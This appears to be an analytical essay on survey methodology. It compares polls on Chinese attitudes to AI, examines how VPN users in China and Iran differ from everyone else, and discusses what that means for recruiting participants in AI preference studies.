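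The Next Web (2020) reports that 9% of people in China expected AI to mostly harm, compared with 43% in Europe and 47% in North America. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* reports that in 2021, 57% of people in Eastern Asia expected AI to mostly help and 13% expected it to mostly harm.

The regional figures limit what China's could have been. If the foundation weighted countries by population, China's share of Eastern Asia was about 86%. The share of people in China who said "mostly help" would then be between 50%, if everyone in the rest of the region said it ((57 − 14) ÷ 0.86), and 66%, if nobody there did (57 ÷ 0.86). By the same reasoning, at most 15% of people in China expected mostly harm.

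| Survey | Fieldwork | Positive answers in China | Negative answers in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Risk Poll | 2019 | not given here | 9% mostly harm |
| World Risk Poll | 2021 | 50–66% mostly help (estimate) | at most 15% mostly harm (estimate) |
| Gillespie and colleagues | 2024–25 | 68% willing to trust | 10% risks outweigh benefits |
| Ipsos | 2025 | about 87% more benefits than drawbacks | not given here |
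| Edelman | 2025 | 87% trust, 54% enthusiastic or passionate | 10% hesitant or resistant |

The panels and the World Risk Poll's interviewers found similar shares of negative answers. The share was 10% in the panels, compared with 9% in the World Risk Poll in 2019 and at most five points more than the panels' figure in 2021. This similarity is the best evidence that pessimism about AI is rare in China, or at least that few people there express it to pollsters. A later section discusses whether they answer frankly.

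Ipsos's figure for positive answers, 87%, is 21 to 37 points above the estimate from the 2021 World Risk Poll. Time could explain some of this gap, because ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Ipsos's Chinese figure rose by nine points in three years, and at that rate it would have risen by about 12 points in four, which leaves 9 to 25 points. Wording alone could account for all of the rest, since two questions in Edelman's survey produced results 33 points apart from the same people.

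The unusual makeup of the panels may still affect their results. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, 57% of people in Eastern Asia chose "mostly help" and 30% chose neither "mostly help" nor "mostly harm". Excluding that 30% raises the "mostly help" share to 81%, which is close to the panel results. People with no opinion about AI are probably concentrated among the old, the rural and those who rarely go online, who also seldom join panels. A survey that leaves them out would show more optimism, even if the people with opinions were split the same way in every group.

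The effects of wording, interviewing and coverage are therefore hard to separate. To separate them, a researcher would have to ask a Chinese online panel and a random sample of households the same question in the same month, with the same "I don't know" option.

### How much could the missing people change the result?

A breakdown by education would help, because it could be combined with census data. Edelman splits some of its Chinese results by age and income, but not by education or by city and countryside. Gillespie and colleagues recorded education, so they could publish one for China.

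Graduates made up 76% of the Chinese sample but, on a generous estimate, 20% of Chinese adults. If graduates trust AI *d* points more than non-graduates do, reweighting the sample to match that 20% share lowers the national trust figure by 0.56 × *d* points.

| Graduates' lead in trust | Reweighted share of Chinese adults who trust AI |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 68% |
| 10 points | 62% |
| 20 points | 57% |
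| 30 points | 51% |
| 52 points | 39% |

The last row matches the average for the study's advanced economies. For China's figure to be that low, about 80% of its graduates but only 29% of its non-graduates would have to trust AI. A gap that large is hard to believe, especially since the interviewers also found few pessimists. A 20-point gap is plausible and would lower the headline figure by 11 points.

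Gillespie and colleagues tested whether age and education explained the differences between countries by holding both constant, and the differences remained. South Korea's sample was almost as educated as China's, with 73% graduates, but it scored only 4.1 out of 7 for trust, compared with China's 5.0. A high share of graduates is therefore not enough to produce Chinese levels of trust.

Like the Moral Machine researchers' comparisons between players, however, this check cannot show how people outside the panels differ from those inside.

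Age seems to matter little in Edelman's Chinese sample, where 88% of people under 35 trusted AI, as did 86% of those aged 55 and over. In Britain, the figures were 59% and 18%. Income matters more. Among the poorest quarter of Chinese respondents, 36% expected that people like them would be left behind by generative AI, compared with 21% of the richest quarter. Edelman defined these quarters within its own samples, so if the Chinese sample is affluent, even its "low-income" group may be better off than many Chinese people, and the true divide could be wider. But even if everyone in China answered as the poorest quarter did, the share would still be well below the American average of 54%.

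### Trust in AI or trust in everything

Another possible explanation for the high scores, apart from who joined the panel, is that people in China report high trust in almost anything pollsters ask about. Edelman (2026) averages trust in business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations into an index. China scored 80, tied with the United Arab Emirates for the highest of 28 countries, while the United States scored 47.

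That puts China 33 points ahead of the United States on trust in general and 55 points ahead on trust in AI. The difference suggests that only about 22 points of the gap in AI trust are specific to AI, though the subtraction is crude because AI is not an institution. Chinese respondents also reported more trust on narrower questions. When Edelman asked whom people trusted to tell the truth about AI, 84% of the Chinese respondents said they trusted online personalities who cover technology, compared with 27% of the Americans.

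General trust can be sincere. Living standards in China have risen enormously within one lifetime, visibly helped by new technology. A person who has seen mobile payments and high-speed trains arrive may reasonably expect good things from AI too. But a company would be wrong to treat the 87% figure as respondents' opinion of its chatbot, because many of them might have given a similar score to a bank.

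People's use of AI also supports the view that the enthusiasm is real. S&P Global (2026) surveyed generative AI use in China, India and South Korea and found that few people had tried AI tools and then stopped, since most non-users had never tried them. People who disliked the technology would presumably have given up more often. This fits the Melbourne and KPMG study, in which 82% of Chinese respondents said they had experienced or seen benefits from AI.

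The same survey shows that Chinese and foreign respondents use different AI products. ChatGPT and Gemini were the two most popular tools in India and South Korea, but China does not allow them, and the most popular tools there were the domestic chatbots Doubao and DeepSeek. Chinese respondents who say they trust AI are usually judging systems their government has approved, so their answers are poor evidence of how they would feel about a foreign chatbot, or about one that answered questions their government forbids.

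## The Beijing VPN experiment: how people who pass the firewall differ

To learn what people in China think of a foreign chatbot, a researcher has to find people who have used one. Most of them had to get past the firewall, usually with a VPN, as did most people in China who have answered a survey on a blocked website. Both groups' answers reflect Chinese opinion only to the extent that VPN users resemble everyone else in the country.

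### How many people use a VPN

Published estimates range from about 3% to about 30% of internet users. China has roughly 1.1 billion people online, so that is the difference between 33 million people and 330 million. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, and Batke and Edelson, in *IV. Evading the Locknet*, cite these figures between them:

| Year | Estimate | Share of whom |
|---|---|---|
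| 2010 | about 3% | internet users (regular buyers of a tool) |
| 2015 | about 5% | urban residents |
| 2015 and 2018 | about 30% | internet users |
| 2022 | about 3% | internet users |

These figures partly measure different things. Someone who once borrowed a friend's VPN to watch a film might count as a user in one survey but not in another about regular purchases. The government has also cracked down on VPNs since 2017, so part of the drop after 2018 may be real. But Batke and Edelson warn that many estimates come from small samples, online surveys or organisations that do not explain their methods. Chinese online panels lean towards young city-dwellers, so they probably overstate VPN use.

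Some commercial figures are inconsistent. IT-Online reports that the market research company GlobalWebIndex estimated there were about 100 million regular VPN users in China, and IT-Online describes them as 14% of the population. They are about 7% of the population, or 14% of the 721 million people online in 2016. The same company, now called GWI, also reported that 25% of Chinese internet users and 51% of Chinese VPN users had visited Facebook. If only VPN users could open Facebook, about half of all Chinese internet users would need a VPN (25 ÷ 51), not the 14% above. Some people may have visited Facebook while abroad, but that can hardly explain so large a difference.

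A leak from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells censorship technology, provides evidence that doesn't depend on what people tell pollsters. For *Behind the Great Firewall*, Batke and Edelson (2026) read the company's weekly reports on internet traffic through two of Xinjiang's three main carriers from January to July 2023.

Google had the most users of any foreign service, with connections from about 48,000 internet addresses on an average day. Batke and Edelson doubled this figure to allow for the missing carrier and rounded it up to 100,000 people, or 0.4% of the region's population. As an upper limit, they used the share of traffic that crossed China's border, which averaged just over 4%. They concluded that a low single-digit percentage of people used VPNs. Fear probably keeps many people in Xinjiang from using a VPN, but Batke and Edelson think the share elsewhere in China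 is still below 10%.

Both limits are uncertain. The 4% is a share of data, and the share of people could be higher. If VPN users sent a fifth of their traffic abroad and used as much data as everyone else, 20% of the population could produce it. The lower limit of 48,000 may be too high, because most of the connections to Google carried too little data to load a page. But it also leaves out people who used black-market VPNs, because Geedge could not see which sites they visited.

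The low estimate fits the 2022 figure and the decline of Lantern, whose tool went from over 4 million monthly users in China at the start of 2023 to fewer than half a million by early 2025. Some of its users may have moved to "airports", underground subscription services that cost about $2 to $26 a month. The share is probably below 10%, but these sources are too imprecise to show whether it is 2% or 8%.

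### What is known about the users

Batke and Edelson suspect that VPN users are concentrated in wealthy urban areas, but know of no recent study that confirms this. None of the estimates above includes a breakdown by age, education or income that a pollster could use for weighting.

William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts compared people who posted from mainland China in 2014 on Twitter, which China blocks, with those who posted on its domestic counterpart, Weibo. Only 39% of the Twitter users had set their account to Chinese, against 99% on Weibo, so many of the Twitter users were probably foreigners or had spent time abroad. The Chinese-language Twitter users were more concentrated in cities and wrote more about technology and politics. But people who post publicly on Twitter are unusual even among VPN users. In a 2018 industry analysis that Batke and Edelson cite, 54% of Chinese VPN users wanted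 better entertainment.

Chen and Yang's student survey is more detailed but covers only two universities in Beijing. In late 2015, 22% of participants at the more prestigious university already used a tool to get past the firewall, compared with 3.4% at the other, which ranked only slightly lower. Among students who stayed in the study to the end, 63% of existing users were men, compared with about 55% of the others. Existing users had also travelled abroad more, and about 84% of them had held an urban household registration before college, compared with 76% of the others.

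Chen and Yang describe the existing users' families as significantly richer and better connected politically, although the paper's combined index of household characteristics hardly differs between the two groups. The groups had the same average age and similar English skills.

VPN use also spreads through friends. Three quarters of the existing users had at least one roommate who used a VPN, compared with about a quarter of the other students. If researchers asked one of these users to pass the survey on, they could end up surveying her whole dormitory.

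### What Chen and Yang did

A survey that compares VPN users with everyone else can't show whether the VPN changed users' opinions or whether people with those opinions were more likely to get one. Chen and Yang separated these explanations by giving VPN access to students who had not sought it. The American Economic Review published their study in 2019, but the figures here come from the 2018 version.

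They recruited 1,807 undergraduates in November 2015. The invitations described a study of students' beliefs in an age of globalisation and did not mention the firewall, so an interest in banned websites should not have affected who signed up. Chen and Yang kept the 331 existing users as a comparison group and randomly divided the other 1,476 students into four groups:

| Group | Students |
|---|---|
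| Free access and encouragement | 650 |
| Free access only | 313 |
| Encouragement only | 328 |
| Neither | 185 |

Students with free access got an 18-month subscription, normally $25 a month, to a fast tool for getting past the firewall. The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students received newsletters that introduced blocked foreign news sites. For the next two, they could earn $2.50 for each correct answer to a news quiz, and the answers were on the front page of the New York Times' Chinese edition. One group received the encouragement without access, to test whether the newsletters alone changed people's answers.

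The server logged the students' visits to foreign websites, and Chen and Yang surveyed everyone again after about 6 and 18 months. About a quarter of the students had dropped out by the last survey, but the rate did not differ between the groups.

Only 55% of students given just free VPN access activated it, while 86% of students who won a subscription to Youku, a Chinese video service, activated theirs within a week. About 40% of the access-only group became active users. They spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, including about 18 on Google services and 9 on YouTube, but only about ten seconds on the New York Times. Fewer than 5% of them regularly read foreign news.

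Encouragement raised the activation rate to 68%. The students began reading the New York Times when the quizzes started to pay, and they kept reading after the payments stopped. The increase averaged only 3.4 minutes a week across all students in the group, but they read much more when there was news that Chinese media did not report, such as the Panama Papers, a leak about the offshore companies of politicians and their relatives. When the free subscription expired, 23% of the students in this group paid to renew it.

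By the final survey, the students with both access and encouragement differed from those without access in several ways:

- They answered 0.9 more questions correctly in a seven-question quiz on politically sensitive news. They did no better on events that Chinese media had covered.
- They expected China's economy to grow by 5.9% in 2017, which was 0.9 points lower than the other students' forecast. Chen and Yang paid for accurate forecasts, so the students had a reason to give their real expectations.
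- Their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10.
- They were 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan to apply to a graduate school abroad, compared with 21.1% of the other students.

They were no more likely to report taking part in protests. Across all measures combined, the median student in this group moved from the 47th to the 55th percentile of all participants.

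### Selection and exposure

People who seek VPN access may already differ from those who don't (selection), and access may then change what they think (exposure). The experiment measures the effect of exposure because it gave access and encouragement to randomly chosen students.

Chen and Yang combined related questions into indexes. The table shows how much each group differed from the students who received neither treatment, in standard deviations. Higher numbers mean students knew more about sensitive events, were more pessimistic about China's economy and were more critical of its government.

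| Group | Knowledge | Economic beliefs | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement only | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Free access only | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Free access and encouragement | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Existing users (not randomised) | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

Having a VPN made little difference unless students used it to read the news. Access alone and encouragement alone each had effects on these three indexes that were too small to distinguish reliably from chance, but together they had a large effect on all three.

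The existing users differed even more from the untreated students, but the experiment can't show how much of that gap came from selection. On political attitudes, the gap was 1.20. If VPN use had changed the existing users as much as free access alone changed the other students, exposure would explain 0.16 of the gap and selection 1.04. If it had changed them as much as free access and encouragement to read the news did together, exposure would explain 0.85 and selection 0.35. Chen and Yang estimate that the experiment changed the students it turned into active users by 1.38, more than the entire gap.

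The split matters little for a survey that reaches only VPN users, because its error includes both parts. On trust in the government, for example, the students without access averaged about 7.4 out of 10, and those with access and encouragement about 5.8. If 3% of a country thought like the second group and 97% like the first, a website survey that reached only the 3% would get an average of 5.8, when the true average is just under 7.4.

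Weighting by age and education would not fix this. The students were all undergraduates of nearly the same age in the same city, so these weights would treat them almost identically, yet the existing users differed from the rest by more than a standard deviation in political attitudes. More detailed background data might remove some of the selection effect, since existing users were more often urban and better travelled. It would not remove the effect of exposure, because reading the New York Times for a year changes a student's opinions but not her home province or her parents.

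Weighting a domestic panel by VPN use instead would require a reliable figure for the share of people who use VPNs, which nobody outside the government seems to have. If 70% of VPN users and 45% of other people support some rule for AI, national support would be about 46% with VPN users at 3% of the population and 52.5% with them at 30%. Published estimates of the share vary too much to show whether the rule has majority support.

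### How a crisis changes who has a VPN

On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram. Hobbs and Roberts used the block to study what happens when a government bans something that many people use for fun. The app VPN Express rose from 1,229th place to sixth by the next measure of Apple's download rankings. About 53% of Instagram's users in mainland China kept using it, a group the researchers roughly estimated at 8 to 16 million people.

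The block also brought a different kind of person past the firewall. New Twitter accounts from mainland China rose more than sixfold that day. About 80% of the new users had set their account to Chinese, compared with 39% of existing users, and 15% lived in Beijing or Shanghai, compared with 30%. Almost 80% of the first accounts they followed belonged to entertainers or athletes. Only 1% of their first ten posts mentioned Hong Kong politics, but by their second day they were discussing it about as often as existing users.

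The newcomers were more like ordinary Chinese internet users, so selection among people who passed the firewall weakened overnight. Exposure to uncensored information then began to affect the newcomers. Views of Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China blocked, including those on human rights and the dissident Liu Xiaobo, also rose sharply, though Hobbs and Roberts could not tell which of those readers were in China.

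*COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern after the authorities locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020. The number of people posting in Chinese on Twitter from mainland China rose by about 40% and later settled about 10% above its old level. If all Twitter users in China followed the same pattern, about 320,000 people joined. In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, the number of users doubled and was still at that level a month later.

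These newcomers were more interested in politics than the Instagram users had been. Compared with Twitter users in Hong Kong, they disproportionately followed foreign news agencies, independent journalists and activists. About nine in ten of those who followed such accounts still did a year later. Views of historical Chinese leaders' Wikipedia pages rose 42% more than views of Chinese Wikipedia as a whole. Chang and colleagues found no comparable, sustained rise in Persian, Russian, German or Italian, the languages of countries where Wikipedia was freely available.

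A third wave may have come with the protests of late 2022. Vesteinsson of Freedom House told VOA that many people used VPNs then to share their views on foreign platforms, but he gave no numbers.

These changes make it risky to compare surveys over time. If a foreign website had polled people in China in August 2014 and again in October, its second sample would have included many more pop fans from smaller cities. The average answer could have changed even if nobody had changed their mind. A crackdown may have the opposite effect and leave mainly the people who are most determined or best able to pay.

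Exposure to uncensored information does not always make people more critical of the government. Chang and colleagues note that surveys in China found rising support for the Communist Party during the pandemic, while more people were getting past the firewall. People may have approved of the government's response to the virus, or foreign news about the American response may have made their own government look good. Respondents may also have hidden their real views. Chang and colleagues did not measure opinions, so they leave the question open.

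### From politics to AI

Chen and Yang's numbers don't apply directly to AI preference studies. Most of their participants had no VPN until the researchers gave them one, and they were elite students whose reactions may have been stronger or weaker than other people's. The experiment also ended in April 2017, before the harshest crackdown on VPNs and more than five years before ChatGPT.

Political attitudes also differ from preferences about AI. A student who has lost trust in the government might want chatbots to refuse requests from the police. Or she might trust a machine more than an official and want AI to take over some of the official's work. Her politics may not matter when she is asked whether a chatbot's reply was too long. People who use a VPN for work or entertainment may also have changed their views little, like the students who received only free access.

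None of these studies compares what VPN users and non-users in China think about AI. The closest evidence is a survey of 1,667 people in *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (2026). More than half of them used airports, a type of circumvention service, and their stated reasons included access to ChatGPT and Netflix.

Wanting to use ChatGPT could bias the sample more than politics does. In 2015, a student might have got a VPN to use Google or YouTube, for reasons that had little to do with AI. Someone who pays for a proxy service to use ChatGPT can take the survey because of her attitude to AI, which is what an AI preference study is meant to measure. She probably finds foreign chatbots more useful than her neighbours would, since she pays and takes a legal risk to use one. A neighbour who tried the same chatbot, disliked it and let her proxy subscription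 lapse can no longer open the survey.

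## Iran: polls recruited through a VPN compared with face-to-face surveys

VPN users are probably less than a tenth of the population in China but seem to be a majority in Iran, because people there have needed a VPN for everyday apps such as Instagram. One polling group regularly recruits Iranians through VPNs and has repeated some questions from face-to-face surveys.

GAMAAN, the Group for Analyzing and Measuring Attitudes in Iran, is a non-profit foundation registered in the Netherlands. Its director is Ammar Maleki, a political scientist at Tilburg University. GAMAAN polls people anonymously online because it believes Iranians hide their views from interviewers who phone or visit them.

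It began in 2019 by posting survey links on social media and asking people to share them. Maleki told Research Live (2022) that since 2021 it has also worked with Psiphon, a popular tool for getting around internet blocks, which sends the link to hundreds of thousands of users.

### Who sees the invitation

The latest survey ran from 20 to 27 June 2026, a few weeks after the long blackout ended. Maleki (2026) reports in *Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War* that Psiphon and two smaller services, Lantern and MahsaNet, showed the invitation to randomly chosen users inside Iran. A VPN provider can identify users in Iran because they connect to it from their real IP addresses. About 97% of participants came through Psiphon.

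The nurse in Kerman could take part without registering, proving her identity, being paid or reading English. The final sample has 770 people from Kerman province alone, while PRISM has no participants living in Iran.

She would still have to be using one of the three services that week, notice the invitation and trust it. Psiphon had 3 to 5 million daily users in Iran after the blackout, and just over 33,000 people completed the questionnaire. Maleki does not report how many users saw the invitation, so the response rate is unknown.

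GAMAAN then removed people living abroad, incomplete or contradictory questionnaires, and anyone who failed a question designed to catch bots and random clicking. That left 31,450 people, who differed a great deal from the target population of literate residents aged 15 and over:

| | Sample before weighting | Target population |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 22.8% | 47.8% |
| Rural residents | 4.8% | 20.3% |
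| University-educated | 67.9% | 25.6% |
| Aged 15–29 | 8.1% | 28.4% |
| Aged 50 and over | 41.2% | 23.4% |
| Living in Tehran province | 33.6% | 18.5% |

The American Foreign Policy Council, a think tank, warned that a survey like this might overrepresent younger, more educated and more urban Iranians. The sample was indeed more educated and more urban than the population, but it was much older.

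Maleki corrected these imbalances by raking, a form of post-stratification that adjusts the weights to match the population on one trait at a time, repeating until all the traits match. He weighted by sex, age, education, province, and urban or rural residence. The weighted sample matches the population on all five, but weighting reduced the effective sample size to 6,211.

Some groups in the sample remain very small. If sex, age, education and rural residence were unrelated, the sample would include only about nine rural women under 30 without a university education, and their answers would represent 2% of the target population, or more than a million people.

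The number of answers to a GAMAAN survey is a poor measure of its precision. *Iranians' Political Preferences in 2024* (2025) reports an effective sample size of 20,492 from 77,216 respondents. In *Trust in the Islamic Republic of Iran Broadcasting (IRIB)*, a question about state television drew 158,395 answers, but the effective sample size was only 1,696.

### Religion online and at the door

GAMAAN's best-known result predates its work with Psiphon. For *Iranians' Attitudes Toward Religion*, Maleki and Tamimi Arab (2020) spread a questionnaire through Telegram, Instagram, WhatsApp, Twitter and Facebook in June 2020. They tried to reach religious minorities and government supporters as well as large general audiences, and analysed answers from 39,981 residents of Iran aged 20 and over.

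A few months earlier, interviewers for the World Values Survey had questioned 1,499 Iranians face to face. The World Values Survey (2023) data file gives a very different picture of the country:

| | GAMAAN, June 2020 | World Values Survey, spring 2020 (unweighted) |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 37% (32% Shi'ite, 5% Sunni) | 97% |
| No religion | 22% "none", 9% atheist, 6% agnostic | 2% |
| Pray daily | 27% five times a day | 64% several times a day |
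| Do not pray | about 60% | 5% |

Different wording explains some of the gap. The World Values Survey recorded the denomination people belonged to, while GAMAAN asked which of more than ten labels came closest to their beliefs. An Iranian from a Muslim family who believes in God but ignores the clergy could be "Muslim" in one survey and "none" in the other. GAMAAN found that 78% believed in God. It also asked about *namaz*, the obligatory ritual prayers, so someone who prays privately in her own words might have said no. But wording alone is very unlikely to explain the difference between 5% and 60%.

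In an article that Informed Comment (2020) republished, GAMAAN's researchers cited a state-backed poll from the same year in which 60% of people said they had not fasted during Ramadan. Most of them gave illness as the reason. That may have been a safe excuse, but many may really have been ill, so the poll only weakly supports the figure on prayer.

Anonymous answers can mislead too. Almost 8% of GAMAAN's weighted sample identified with Zoroastrianism, Iran's main religion before Islam. Christianity Today extrapolated this to 5.6 million people, which is too high because the survey covered only the country's 47 million literate adults. But even among those adults, 8% would be well over 3 million people, compared with the 25,000 Zoroastrians counted in the 2011 census.

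Stausberg, Tamimi Arab and Maleki (2023), in *Survey Zoroastrians*, accept that there are far fewer actual Zoroastrians than the survey result suggests. They explain the result as people expressing an identity they aspire to, tied to nationalism and pride in Iran's ancient civilisation. An anonymous questionnaire let these people say something they could not say to an official, but their answers do not literally describe their religion.

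The 2026 survey offers a better test of VPN recruitment because it repeated questions from the World Values Survey. These are the shares who called each part of life "very important":

| | Face to face, 2020 | Through VPNs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 93.9% | 88.9% |
| Work | 78.0% | 78.2% |
| Friends | 28.6% | 34.0% |
| Religion | 69.4% | 22.2% |

The VPN polls and the face-to-face surveys produced similar answers on family, work and friends, but their results on religion differed by 47 points. GAMAAN believes people answered the interviewers truthfully on harmless subjects but lied about religion because it was dangerous to discuss.

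Selection could produce the same pattern. Secular and devout Iranians presumably value their families about equally, so a sample with too many secular people would still give accurate results on family but inaccurate results on religion. Opinion may also have changed in the six years between the surveys, during which two nationwide protest movements arose and were violently suppressed.

### Two polls after the same war

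Two political polls from autumn 2025, taken after the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June, avoid the six-year delay. GAMAAN's *Iranians’ Attitudes Toward the 12-Day War* (2025) reports on 30,372 people who answered through Psiphon from 24 to 28 September. In *Iranian Public Opinion Soon After the Twelve-Day War*, Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay (2025) of CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, report on a telephone poll of 1,000 Iranians between 13 September and 13 October. They used a probability sample of landline numbers.

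In the telephone poll, 90% said Iran had succeeded in punishing Israel with its missiles, and 86% said the government had succeeded in providing for people's needs during the war. In GAMAAN's poll, 58% said the state had failed to protect the people and 34% said it had defended them. These answers do not contradict each other outright, because someone could believe both that the missiles hit their targets and that the state left civilians exposed. But the two polls would give a foreign government very different ideas of how Iranians felt about the war.

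The two polls can be compared more closely on nuclear weapons. A slim majority in the telephone poll wanted Iran to develop atomic bombs as well as nuclear power, but only 36% of GAMAAN's respondents wanted Iran to build nuclear weapons, and 49% were opposed. Leaving out the 15% with no opinion raises support in GAMAAN's poll to 42%, so part of the gap may come from how each poll handled undecided people.

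Fear probably doesn't explain the rest of the gap. Iran's official position was that it did not want a bomb, so frightened phone respondents had reason to understate their support for one. That would make the true gap larger.

GAMAAN's respondents have since become more opposed to the government. In June 2026, 47% saw regime change as a precondition for any improvement, and only 13% preferred the Islamic Republic to other political systems, about seven points fewer than a year earlier. The Islamic Republic had killed and arrested large numbers of protesters in January, which could easily have changed people's minds. The months of blackout may also have changed who was using Psiphon, as earlier crises changed who got past the firewall in China.

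### What widespread VPN use can rule out

Critics of VPN recruitment worry that it misses people who do not use a VPN. According to Maleki, about 85% of Iranians are online, and a university study in Iran found that 84% of internet users have circumvention tools. These figures imply that about 71% of the population has such tools. GAMAAN's website gives estimates of 80% and 90%, which imply 72%.

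The bias identity from the start shows how much this helps. Suppose a poll reaches typical VPN users, and their support for some proposal is 20 points higher than non-users' support:

| Share of people who use a VPN | Error in the national figure |
|---|---|
| 71% (Iran) | 0.29 × 20 = 5.8 points |
| 30% (highest estimates for China) | 0.70 × 20 = 14 points |
| 3% (lowest estimates for China) | 0.97 × 20 = 19.4 points |

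The same difference of opinion does over three times as much damage at China's lowest estimate as it does in Iran.

Widespread VPN use also limits how far the poll's result can be from the national share. If 71% of people use a VPN and 13.4% of those users prefer the Islamic Republic, the national share must be between 10%, if no non-users prefer it, and 39%, if all non-users do (0.71 × 13.4 + 29). Even the higher figure is short of a majority. In a country where only 10% used a VPN, the same result would allow any share from 1% to 91%.

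Leaving out people without VPNs can explain only part of the religion gap. Even if every Iranian without a VPN called religion very important, the national figure would rise from 22% to 45%, 25 points below the face-to-face result. The rest of the gap must come from some combination of real change, dishonest answers to interviewers, and differences between GAMAAN's respondents and other VPN users.

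### Are the respondents typical VPN users?

A difference in views between the people who answer and other VPN users would damage GAMAAN's results more than the missing non-users do. The 71% figure covers people who use any circumvention tool, but Psiphon's daily users are only about 3% to 6% of Iran's population, and most of them did not answer. If the people who answer are 10 points more hostile to the government than other VPN users, that adds the full 10 points to the error, however common VPNs are.

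GAMAAN tests its weighted samples against outside figures. In 2026, 36.2% of the weighted sample had a job, compared with 36.6% in official statistics, and the distributions of household income and health insurance were also close. This is reassuring about the weighting, but some of the agreement comes simply from correcting the sex ratio. Most workers in Iran are men, so reducing the weight of men in a sample that is 77% male will lower the employment rate whatever the respondents think about politics.

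The match on language was worse. About 70% of the weighted sample spoke Persian at home, 10 percentage points more than in the reference figures, and most of the larger minority languages were under-represented.

Past voting would be a more relevant benchmark, but it cannot provide an independent check on GAMAAN's 2020 religion survey because Maleki and Tamimi Arab included past voting in the weights. With those weights, 26% of the sample had voted for Ebrahim Raisi or another conservative in the 2017 presidential election, close to the official 29%.

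Before weighting, only 4% of respondents had voted for the conservatives, about a seventh of the official share. To correct for this, the survey weighted some 1,600 conservative voters to represent more than a quarter of the population. This works only if conservatives who answered an exile-run survey about religion resembled those who didn't, and those who answered seem likely to have been less devout.

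Maleki did not weight the 2026 sample by past vote or political orientation, so the weighting does not directly correct for any shortage of government supporters. Recruitment through Psiphon may reach more of them than links on social media did, and the demographic weights may also reduce any shortage.

Repeat participation is another warning sign. Maleki reports that 23% of respondents in 2026 had taken part in a GAMAAN survey before, and stresses that most were new. But even if a million of the roughly 56 million people in the target population had answered earlier surveys, they would make up less than 2% of a random sample. Either some people are much more likely than others to answer GAMAAN's surveys, or the survey draws on a pool far smaller than Iran's VPN users as a whole.

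Protesters may be over-represented too. A quarter of the 2026 respondents said they had joined the January protests, which Maleki converts to 14 million people. He also cites assessments that several million people were on the streets at the peak. Both figures can be right if different people went out on different days, or if many attended only briefly. But the gap could also arise if protesters were more willing than other people to answer the survey.

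The recruitment route may also affect how GAMAAN's results change over time. The share who wanted regime change rose from 42% in February 2022 to 60% that December, then fell back to 40% by February 2024. The December survey took place at the height of a national uprising and was also the only one for which GAMAAN recruited through satellite television channels, so the effect of the uprising can't be separated from the effect of recruiting those channels' viewers.

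### How much people hide from interviewers

GAMAAN defends its polls mainly by arguing that the alternative is worse. People who distrust a foreign pollster can ignore a link, but someone who answers her landline has to talk to a stranger who knows her number.

Gallagher and colleagues tested how much reluctance to express distrust distorts their results. When interviewers asked directly, 52% of people said they trusted the authorities of the Islamic Republic. In two list experiments, which conceal each person's answer (see the next section), the figures were 44.1% and 46.5%. Reluctance therefore seems to add about 5 to 8 points to reported trust. List experiments are imprecise with 1,000 people, and someone who suspects that the caller works for the state may not trust the list to conceal their answer.

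An error of 8 points would not close the gap on religion. Subtracting it from the face-to-face figure would leave 61%, while including non-users could raise GAMAAN's figure to at most 45%. The telephone result makes it hard to attribute the whole 47 points to lying, but it doesn't rule that out, because fear may be stronger when an interviewer is in the home or when the subject is religion.

CISSM's *Methodological Note* (2026) offers further evidence that people speak freely, but some of it is weak. In a September 2021 poll, only 3.1% of respondents agreed with the government on everything, and the rest contradicted it strongly at least once. But a cautious person could complain about the government's handling of the economy and still praise its leader. CISSM also found that its results from that month were within four points of Gallup's on major issues such as presidential approval. Both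 pollsters used telephone interviews, so they could have shared an error.

Landlines seem to be a smaller problem. In March 2023 CISSM surveyed about 750 people on landlines and 250 on mobile phones, and found only two minor differences between the two groups' answers. But with samples this small, it could easily have missed a difference of 5 points.

Some people don't respond to telephone polls either. A 2021 poll by IranPoll, CISSM's usual contractor, had a 79% cooperation rate, which the opposition broadcaster Iran International called "too good to be true". By autumn 2025 the cooperation rate had fallen to 65%, and the overall response rate was 50%. By the bias identity, if those who answered were 10 points more favourable to the government than the half who didn't, the result would be 5 points too high.

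In CISSM's survey, 22% of respondents told interviewers that Iranians are generally afraid to voice political opinions, and only 6% of that group said they trusted the authorities. These respondents were evidently willing to criticise the government to a stranger, but others like them may have hung up.

Fear affected GAMAAN's respondents too. A quarter of them chose "I don't know / I prefer not to answer" when the anonymous questionnaire asked whether they had joined the protests.

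The true level of religious commitment in Iran is probably between the two surveys' estimates, which are very far apart. The evidence is stronger that many Iranians reject the state's religious rules, because it doesn't depend on GAMAAN. In CISSM's telephone poll, 65% said nobody should confront women who go without a headscarf in public, and in GAMAAN's 2020 survey, 72% opposed the law that requires one.

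### Asking Iranians about AI

The Moral Machine's website reached some Iranians, but it would have counted those using a VPN with a foreign server as foreigners. Its Iranian sample therefore leaves out these VPN users, whereas GAMAAN's VPN-recruited polls leave out people who don't use a VPN.

Researchers could also interview people in Iran by telephone. Gallup, which asked the World Risk Poll's questions about AI, still polls Iranian residents on other subjects. Gallup's *The Islamic Republic of Iran 2024 Methodology* (2025) reports 1,007 completed interviews, about 70% of them on landlines. Telephone interviews can include short questions, such as whether AI will mostly help or harm, but it would be hard for respondents to compare two long chatbot replies read aloud.

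A study that asks people to compare AI replies could recruit through Psiphon, as GAMAAN does. Most Iranians use a VPN, many just to reach ordinary apps, so the sample would depend less on enthusiasm for foreign chatbots than a similar sample in China would. It might give a fair idea of whether Persian replies are clear, polite or too long, because GAMAAN's results on family and work were close to those of face-to-face surveys.

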